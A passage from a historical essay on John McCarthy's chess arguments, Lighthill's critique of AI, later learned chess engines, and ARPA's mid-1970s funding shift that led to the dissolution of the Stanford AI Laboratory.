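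Programs reached master level without this. In 1980 Belle, a machine with special chess hardware, won a play-off for the world computer championship against Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that searched selectively. Marsland thought the result was perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than made up for a lack of knowledge. Belle earned a US master rating in 1983, five years after the deadline for McCarthy's bet.

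In his 1974 thesis, Hans Berliner used a chess endgame position to argue that programs needed a global strategy, because a program that looked only five half-moves ahead would just move its king towards the centre. In 1989 McCarthy asked entrants in the world computer chess championship to try the position. He reported in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) that every program solved it in three to twenty seconds by brute force, helped by tables of positions it had already examined. He thought a person would instead reason that the black king had to stay near a dangerous white pawn, so the white king could walk round the other pawns and capture one from behind. If the white king started a few squares further away, a program would have to search deeper, but a person would find the plan no harder to see.

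McCarthy disliked the change. A newsgroup post by mclure (1981), *John McCarthy and computer chess*, describes him complaining about it over dinner. He still thought it plausible, in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989), that known techniques and better hardware would beat the world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. McCarthy compared the field to geneticists who had bred fruit flies for racing and would mainly have ended up with "very fast fruit flies".

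Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how closely improvements in chess programs tracked computing power. In programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength, but algorithms improved over the same decades, so that figure may include gains that came partly from better algorithms. They also cite a finding that a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single ordinary computer of 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. McCarthy had predicted in 1989 that search could still become thousands or even millions of times more efficient, and he was right that there was a lot left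 to gain.

### Chess ideas that nobody programmed

McCarthy had imagined people putting patterns into programs "in an easy and flexible way", but programs learned them instead. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games, and became stronger than any person by playing against itself.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that went with particular plans, and kept a pattern only if another program could learn from it and it contained something that human games did not. They made chess puzzles from the remaining patterns, and four top grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples. The sample was small, but it showed that even some of the world's best players had something to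 learn. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a 2024 network that had learned to recognise a fortress, a defensive position that a stronger opponent cannot break.

Learned knowledge can now replace most of the explicit search, at least up to grandmaster level. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on positions from 10 million human games, with every legal move scored by the chess program Stockfish. Without a search procedure, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. However, it had learned from a program that does search. Search also still improves play. In the same study, the Leela Chess Zero program rated 2418 when it used only its network's evaluations of positions, and 2858 with a modest search added.

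Later evidence supports McCarthy's claim that chess requires look-ahead, whatever the player is made of. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, confirmed and extended earlier evidence that the chess engine Leela's neural network looks ahead even when it runs without search. They could read later moves of a winning line from the network's internal activity, and disturbing that activity made the network less likely to choose the right first move. Nobody had programmed the network to look ahead. It developed the ability because it had to play good chess, as McCarthy's argument predicts.

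McCarthy's argument about Go has fared less well. He wrote in 1974 that a good Go program would certainly have to divide the board into separate problems, and he still thought so in 1997. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 using trained networks and search, and its designers wrote no procedure for dividing the board. The networks may do something similar internally, but people did not have to work out a method first.

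### Landing, driving and the general-purpose robot

Lighthill's best example of conventional engineering was an automatic landing system for aircraft. It used classical control methods, and the British authorities had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy agreed that nobody should use AI for that job, because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. To land on a dirt strip with no radio, however, a system would have to find the strip, tell it apart from a road and notice any cows, potholes or mud. Driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still and would "definitely require AI techniques", which were not nearly ready.

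McCarthy was right about driving. In 2026 driverless taxis carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities, using trained neural networks to recognise other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Conventional control engineering still steers and brakes the car, but it could not have identified what was in front of the car. The taxis also support McCarthy's view that basic research was worth funding, since much of the work on learning and vision was done before anyone could use it to drive a car.

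But a driverless taxi does one job and is not a general-purpose robot, so Lighthill would have called it advanced automation. He could also have pointed out that its developers succeeded by working for years on the details of roads and traffic, as he had advised.

Lighthill refused to speculate about general-purpose machines beyond the end of the twentieth century. He reported a general view among people who had studied the work that nobody would build a highly general system that could learn and use a large body of knowledge before then, and nobody did. He was wrong, however, to expect the field to break up as automation and brain science separated. The same kinds of trained network now play chess, translate and recognise objects.

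Lighthill counted programs without bodies as robots, so today's large language models are close to the general-purpose robot he called a mirage. They converse, write software and prove theorems. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, even GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model that nobody designed for chess, reached a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess and solved two-thirds of the test puzzles. This is roughly the amateur level Lighthill found in the best specialised chess programs of 1972.

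Lighthill's scepticism has held up longer for robots. Companies are building humanoid robots that can learn a variety of tasks, but as of 2026 no robot can do all the physical work that a person can do in an unfamiliar house.

### Knowledge supplied by hand

Lighthill was largely right that the successful programs of his time depended on knowledge that people had built in. McCarthy did not dispute this, but he objected that Lighthill had missed why it was interesting. Nobody knew a good general way to represent knowledge of the world in a computer, and much AI research addressed this problem. McCarthy wrote that most researchers thought they would have to make progress on it before machines could acquire much knowledge for themselves.

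It mostly happened the other way round. AlphaZero acquired its knowledge of chess and its way of representing that knowledge together, in training. Lighthill did not foresee this either. He wrote that learning programs were not considered applicable to chess at the time, that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted. Phones now routinely recognise both handwriting and speech. His account of AI in 1972 was harsh but mostly accurate. Its weakness was that he treated the failure of hand-built programs as evidence about general programs of any kind.

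McCarthy conceded more about practical applications than one might expect. He thought AI had made significant contributions, but mostly ones peripheral to its central ideas, with DENDRAL the main exception. Lisp and timesharing were useful, but people could have developed them without AI in mind.

McCarthy claimed that AI had had a greater effect on psychology. Behaviourists had tried to explain behaviour only by connections between things an observer could measure. Psychologists influenced by AI now attributed complex internal data structures to people and animals, because models with such structures could produce behaviour that the older models could not. Lighthill had also written that computer models had brought new attitudes to psychology, so the dispute was mainly about which category of research deserved the credit. Sutherland, a psychologist, credited basic AI research. One of his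 examples was semantic networks, which represent knowledge as links between concepts and which psychologists had adopted from AI researchers.

McCarthy thought AI had done little for the study of nerve cells beyond exposing weak theories. He doubted that the psychologist Donald Hebb's cell assemblies, groups of neurons that strengthen their connections by firing together, would learn much without additional organisation. Modern neural networks have a lot of it, including training methods that adjust every connection to reduce errors, so they don't refute him. But nothing in his review suggests that he expected networks of simple units to become the main method of AI.

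### "Did We Deserve It?"

Under this heading McCarthy criticized his own field. He first repeated a complaint from his debate outline, that some researchers were satisfied when a computer did something new, and he now called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. He added that their papers often gave no coherent account of how the program worked. He also complained that a computing newsletter printed the moves from computer chess tournaments as if the players were human and nobody could look inside them. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what kind of position it was and how a later program could do better.

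Sandmann and colleagues answered this sort of question about Leela by working out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped at each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, often a sacrifice, but the final output was a quieter move. When the researchers adjusted the internal activity to counteract a bias toward safety in the later layers, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. The right line was already in the calculation but the network did not choose it, which is the opposite of the usual mistake in 1974. Researchers took years to reach the point where they could discover this, because a trained network is much harder to read than the programs McCarthy complained about.

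His second complaint was that mathematicians worked only on theories they could already express mathematically. He gave control theory and statistical decision theory as examples of good mathematics with "little relevance to AI". In statistical decision theory, a decision-maker weighs each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the best average result. McCarthy thought the theory had done harm, because its success in sorting signals into classes had led people to confuse perception with sorting.

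This judgement has held up poorly. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is a classifier that assigns probabilities to 128 ranges of winning chances for each legal move. If it gave equal probability to a 40% and a 60% chance of winning, the move's value would be 50%. The program plays the move with the highest value, which is almost textbook statistical decision theory. Developers train large language models in a related way, to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. McCarthy's old point about description still holds for robots, but he did not expect that a network trained to choose among labels could develop some of the description by itself, as Leela's network did with future moves.

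The third complaint was about over-promising. Every so often someone invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once people gave it the relevant knowledge. McCarthy listed the General Problem Solver, simple versions of predicate logic (the kind of formalism he favoured), the programming language PLANNER and perhaps Carnegie Mellon's production systems, which work by if-then rules. Belief in two of these schemes had led people to publish predictions with dates, and these had failed. He thought one such scheme would probably prove adequate eventually, but he asked inventors to be more guarded in the meantime. The most general systems so far get most of their knowledge from training data, so they are not quite what he had in mind.

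McCarthy also regretted that nobody had written a good general review of AI, and suspected that researchers were too confused about what they had achieved for anyone to write one. He judged that AI had been "only moderately successful" overall. He guessed that it was making solid progress faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical sciences. He would not name a date by which a failure to reach master-level chess should count against the whole field, because he did not see how anyone could choose one.

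## ARPA's change of direction and the end of the original laboratory, 1974 to 1980

McCarthy would not name a date by which AI should have succeeded, but a few months after his review of Lighthill appeared, he was arguing with ARPA about schedules. SAIL's position had looked secure in July 1974. *Recent Research in Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Programming, and Network Protocols* (Earnest, 1974) covered three Stanford projects that ARPA funded under a single order: McCarthy's project, Feigenbaum's project, and Vinton Cerf's work on computer networks. Licklider, who had given McCarthy his first ARPA contract, was back in charge of IPTO. Early in 1975, however, he sent McCarthy detailed criticisms of SAIL's new proposal.

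### AI as insurance

McCarthy's reply, in a file dated 21 February 1975, was friendly. He told Licklider that SAIL's group leaders now understood what ARPA wanted, and that one of them had said the comments "restored his faith in the government". He promised a new version by 6 March, with an introduction that people outside science could mostly follow and the technical matter in appendices. He did not want to leave out the technical matter, because a congressional staffer or the National Academy of Sciences might have to review it.

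Licklider had also asked whether SAIL could suppress all mention of chess. He had good reason to ask, since some members of Congress objected to research on games, according to the National Research Council. McCarthy answered with Kronrod's comparison of chess to fruit flies, and explained that SAIL was using a chess problem to study human reasoning, not proposing to build a chess player. He also offered an analogy with a problem in military intelligence.

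On 7 March McCarthy wrote again, objecting to the amount of scheduling ARPA wanted, its focus on applications that SAIL could produce immediately, and its demand that SAIL fit in with the plans of IPTO's committees. He said SAIL could meet these conditions in some respects, but in others they would be "disastrous" for the laboratory and for what the Pentagon should get out of the research.

McCarthy then argued that researchers could plan for some results in AI, but that others might come as sudden breakthroughs with great military value. His example was a remotely piloted aircraft that could think about tactics as well as a person but at electronic speed. He said that ARPA had bought insurance by supporting AI. He put the probability at better than 90% that such a breakthrough, if it had occurred, would have happened in an American laboratory supported by ARPA. He compared this with nuclear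 fission, which scientists discovered in Germany just before the Second World War but which, by good fortune, the United States followed up and Germany did not.

McCarthy added that the best strategy for getting a breakthrough was slightly different from the best one for producing results in the next year, so ARPA would get less insurance for its money if it insisted on yearly results. He said he was not asking for unconditional support, but he thought this insurance was perhaps the strongest reason for the Defense Department to fund AI.

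It was a good reason for the United States to pay for basic AI research but a weaker reason for ARPA to do so, since a breakthrough in an NSF-funded laboratory would also be American. Licklider also could not use it to work out how much to spend on such insurance. McCarthy did not explain his 90% figure, though it presumably reflected how much of the field depended on ARPA. An outline written that spring for an AI research plan gave a guess of 75% for ARPA's share of the field's support, and called it unsound to rely so heavily on one source.

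On 27 March McCarthy left for three months in Japan, with Earnest in charge of the laboratory.

### The Easter Message

Three days later, on Easter Sunday, Licklider began a long message to the researchers he funded. He saw ARPA's new director, George Heilmeier, on the Monday before sending it on 2 April. Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA, had come to ARPA from the Pentagon's research directorate, where he had heard many complaints about IPTO.

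Licklider (1975) warned that ARPA's leadership increasingly wanted only research that had a military "buyer" ready to take it over. People in IPTO took it for granted that computers which understood language or interpreted satellite photographs would be very important to the military. Heilmeier asked who in the Defense Department needed the work and would put some money into it now. He wanted IPTO to get computers to read Morse code through noise, pick out key words in speech, help with sonar and solve the Pentagon's software problems. Licklider noted sadly that the list left out some of his main aims, such as automatic interpretation of photographs.

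After the Monday meeting, Licklider could report Heilmeier's instructions on AI precisely. ARPA would stop funding the field in "an open-ended stream-of-research way" and redirect most of its AI research towards testing how well the field could already serve real defence needs. It also wanted the NSF or a similar agency to take over the basic research, or at least pay a fairer share of it.

For the time being, Heilmeier was keeping IPTO's total AI budget the same in fiscal 1976 as in fiscal 1975, but it now had to cover applications as well as basic research. If IPTO moved a fifth of the money to applications, for example, basic research would lose that fifth unless another agency replaced it. Heilmeier had not decided how to split the money, but Licklider expected him to impose a split if IPTO moved too slowly. Some contracts would be extended by only about six months while IPTO redirected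 the work.

Past spending made AI hard to defend. Licklider wrote that ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research in more than ten years, and that most people, when asked what the money had done for national defence, said "I don't know" or "nothing". The planning outline gave the total as more than $35 million over ten years. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because both are minimums and the documents may have counted different programmes, but they suggest that ARPA had no agreed total. The $9.2 million that SAIL spent up to 1973 would be about a quarter of the lower figure and less than a fifth of the higher one.

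IPTO replied that AI research had contributed to timesharing and to standard programming techniques, and that programs such as DENDRAL performed as well as human experts. Licklider knew this would not satisfy Pentagon administrators, who wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were.

He thought they were partly right. IPTO had always been weak at getting its results to the rest of the Defense Department, and he conceded that the scientists were "probably actually" working too much for one another. He proposed adding companies and military laboratories to turn university research into working systems, so that a technique might move from Lisp to COBOL, a standard language for administrative computing, in three years instead of thirty. He had been planning to return to MIT in September, but feared that Heilmeier would replace him with someone interested only in applications.

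### SAIL's proposal in 1975

On 25 August IPTO sent McCarthy its first reaction to the revised proposal. The total cost was considerably more than ARPA had available. Headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning because understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems". Terry Winograd, whose blocks program Lighthill had admired, now worked at Stanford. IPTO complained that his section of the proposal was still too vague, but it liked the new direction of the vision research.

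On 7 October, however, Earnest told the group leaders that ARPA's funding would probably continue at about its current level for the next 18 months or so.

But the laboratory had to do much more to justify the money than it had in the years when its director filed no quarterly reports. David Russell, who had succeeded Licklider, asked for a jargon-free summary of recent accomplishments at the level of *Scientific American*. He then asked for milestones for each part of the basic AI programme up to fiscal 1980, and for a few survey articles, because highly technical ones would not sell well to management.

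In one of the summaries, the robotics group had emphasized possible uses in remotely piloted aircraft, but Earnest was not convinced that the connection was close enough to be worth mentioning. Russell had meanwhile moved vision research from the basic AI programme to one called Image Understanding, and automatic programming to Software Technology. Some of SAIL's research could therefore continue under headings that management found easier to accept.

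### The 1977 cut and Major Ivanov

Formal reasoning was harder to present this way, and ARPA tried to cut its funding in March 1977, as Earnest's 18 months were running out. SAIL had proposed $566,000 for basic AI, formal reasoning and the mathematical theory of computation. ARPA's revised budget was $200,000, or 35% of that.

McCarthy (1977) told David Carlstrom, a programme manager at IPTO, that ARPA's decision to reduce SAIL's funding was a serious mistake. He asked for $300,000, including $80,000 for the theory of computation. SAIL would work at its originally planned level and seek the rest of the money elsewhere, especially from the NSF, which he expected to hear from by the autumn. Without the extra $100,000, he would have to reduce the work in July. He doubted that he could fully convince ARPA, since it had already made its decision.

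McCarthy had just rewritten the case for the research. *Basic Research in Artificial Intelligence and Formal Reasoning* (1977) returned to the comparison with military intelligence he had offered Licklider two years earlier. It described an imaginary program called ANALYST, which would read intelligence reports and look for signs of what an adversary knew or intended.

In the example, a Major Alexei Ivanov goes to Damascus airport, pays cash for a ticket and takes the next flight to Moscow. Russians usually buy their tickets from the state travel agency, so ANALYST infers that he is probably in a hurry. It then finds that he had accepted an invitation he could not keep if he went to Moscow. Ivanov may also be a radar expert, and the Americans are trying to work out how a certain Russian radar varies its frequency. ANALYST concludes that the Russians probably think the Americans will soon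 succeed.

The story is contrived, as the proposal stated, but it contains real problems in logic. Suppose that Pat knows Mike's telephone number, and that Mike and Mary have the same number. A program that substitutes equals for equals will conclude that Pat knows Mary's number. This does not follow, because Pat may not know that they share one. But if Pat dialled Mike's number, Pat also dialled Mary's. McCarthy's solution was to treat concepts as objects. Dialling involves the number itself, but knowing involves a concept of it, and the concepts of Mike's number and Mary's number are different even when the numbers are the same.

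ANALYST also has to conclude tentatively that Ivanov is in a hurry, without ruling out every other explanation, and withdraw that conclusion if it is told, say, that the travel agency was closed that day. Ordinary deduction cannot do this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added. McCarthy had found a partial solution, a formula that let a program assume that the only relevant things were those it could show to exist. He developed this into circumscription, published in 1980, which became one of his best-known contributions to AI.

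The research was therefore productive, but McCarthy would have struggled with the questions Heilmeier was then asking. In his statement to Congress for fiscal 1978, published by DARPA, Heilmeier said he owed its members answers about what the agency was trying to do, what was new in its approach, what difference success would make, and what the costs and milestones were. McCarthy could answer the first two. But he had no realistic date for ANALYST, which depended mainly on solving problems that nobody had begun to study. Money was not the main obstacle, since Heilmeier asked for $52.9 million for space surveillance for that year alone, about as much as Licklider thought ARPA had spent on basic AI research in more than a decade.

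### Other sponsors

It is unclear whether ARPA found the extra $100,000, but formal reasoning survived at Stanford, and SAIL got money from the NSF. In January 1978, McCarthy and Binford sent the NSF a four-page proposal, *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL)*. Thomas Binford led the laboratory's work on vision and robotics, and an NSF budget labelled 1978 was paying about half his salary in June 1980. SAIL was also helping Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, develop the S-1 computer. *An Operating System for the S-1 Computer* (McCarthy and Baskett, 1979) proposed continuing that work for another year.

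| Date | Sponsor | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | ARPA | Basic AI, formal reasoning, theory of computation | $566,000 proposed; $200,000 offered; $300,000 requested in reply |
| 1978 to June 1980 | NSF | The budget that paid about half of Binford's salary | $600,000, with about $446,000 spent |
| October 1980 | NSF | McCarthy's basic research for three years from July 1981 | $417,592 requested |

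These sums cover different work over different periods, so their total is not SAIL's yearly income. The laboratory as a whole may have lost much less than the cut to formal reasoning suggests.

NSF money was also less useful for keeping a large group together. McCarthy had warned Carlstrom that the NSF rarely paid for research associates, the experienced staff who were neither professors nor students. *Basic Research in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1980), for example, includes a budget of $334,983 over three years, apparently left over from an earlier request. It covered part of McCarthy's salary, two graduate students, and a small part of a secretary's and a systems programmer's time.

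In the same proposal McCarthy complained that ARPA and other agencies had caused "a serious imbalance" by emphasizing immediate applications. He argued that it was hard enough to decide what the basic problems were without having to turn everything into a demonstration within two years. He said sponsors had understood the need for basic research somewhat better since 1978, soon after Heilmeier left ARPA. His long-term aim was a program that people could tell facts about the world and that would use them to achieve its goals. He did not expect to start building it for perhaps five years.

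### McCarthy gives up the laboratory

In 1979 SAIL left the foothills for Margaret Jacks Hall on the main campus. Stanford had renovated the building to make it safer in earthquakes and wanted the whole Computer Science Department there. McCarthy told Aspray that the laboratory got less space than it should have. The musicians stayed in the old building, which Stanford barely maintained, until the university tore it down in about 1987.

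McCarthy dissolved the laboratory as an organisation in 1980 because he "didn't want to be responsible for getting money for other people". He laid off Earnest and the business manager and ended the research groups' shared administration. The group leaders were by then senior enough to apply for their own grants. Binford kept a robotics laboratory, while Zohar Manna and David Luckham, who worked on the theory and verification of programs, found their own sponsors. McCarthy kept a small Formal Reasoning Group with a few research associates and students.

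ARPA's change of direction probably contributed to McCarthy's decision to close the laboratory. By the late 1970s he could no longer rely on one proposal to one sponsor, but had to deal with several sponsors and give ARPA milestones, summaries and military examples, the kind of work he had always avoided. However, he did not tell Aspray that ARPA had forced him to close the laboratory, and the groups carried on without it. Stanford lost a shared organisation, a director who raised money for everyone, and the administrator who had run the laboratory day to day.

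### Lighthill's influence in the United States

According to the National Research Council, Lighthill's report raised doubts about American AI funding and led the Defense Department to set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess ARPA's programme. The panel included leading AI researchers, asked some of the same questions as Lighthill and informed Heilmeier before he became ARPA's director. The council says that Lighthill's report and the panel's then led ARPA to move money out of robotics and towards research with a military mission.

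The evidence for this is thin. The National Research Council relies here on a 1982 study by James Fleck and acknowledges that it drew little on the funding agencies' own records. It also quotes Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran ARPA's computing office, who said Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

ARPA's correspondence from 1975 supports Amarel. Licklider described Heilmeier's objections at length without mentioning Lighthill, and traced them to complaints from offices in the Defense Department. The planning outline from that spring doesn't mention Lighthill either, though it names Whitaker, a Pentagon official who had questioned whether AI had helped to solve defence problems. If Lighthill's report had been an important part of Heilmeier's case, Licklider would probably have warned the researchers, some of whom had already replied to it. Heilmeier could still have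 read the report without citing it.

The dates don't fit well either. McCarthy remembered ARPA turning against robotics in about 1970, two years before Lighthill finished his report.

Heilmeier also differed from Lighthill in his main objection, which was that AI had no military users. But both men liked the same sort of work. Lighthill had praised Feigenbaum's DENDRAL, and HASP, in which Feigenbaum applied AI to sonar, was one of the few AI projects that suited Heilmeier's priorities. Lighthill may have encouraged American sceptics somewhat, but the Pentagon had its own reasons for changing direction.

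### How far funding fell

Later writers often call the mid-1970s an "AI winter", a term first used in 1984 for a period of reduced funding and interest. ARPA did end some programmes, including Roberts's speech-understanding programme. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to that programme's target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and researchers and officials disagreed about the result. ARPA did not fund the five-year continuation that Roberts had intended. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but "that wasn't enough to save it".

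The National Research Council's finding that ARPA's money for Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon did not "diminish much" is weaker evidence against a collapse than it looks, because the council was describing the tighter supervision that began under Roberts. Earnest's forecast of steady funding is better evidence for 1975 and 1976. After that, SAIL's research on formal reasoning faced a severe cut, and by 1980 ARPA was paying a shrinking share of the laboratory's costs. McCarthy's view that ARPA's doctrines changed more than the work therefore fits the laboratory's robotics better than his own research. He also told Aspray that the researchers ARPA supported were a much more stable group than the officials who supported them, and this was true even in formal reasoning.

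In 1983 ARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme and committed $1 billion to it over ten years, mostly for applications. In 1984 ARPA spent $21.6 million on basic AI research, about 49% of the federal total. If the 1975 guess of 75% was roughly right, other agencies had taken on a larger share of the basic research, as Heilmeier wanted, though the two percentages measure slightly different things. In 1989 McCarthy's Formal Reasoning Group was still funded "almost entirely" by ARPA.
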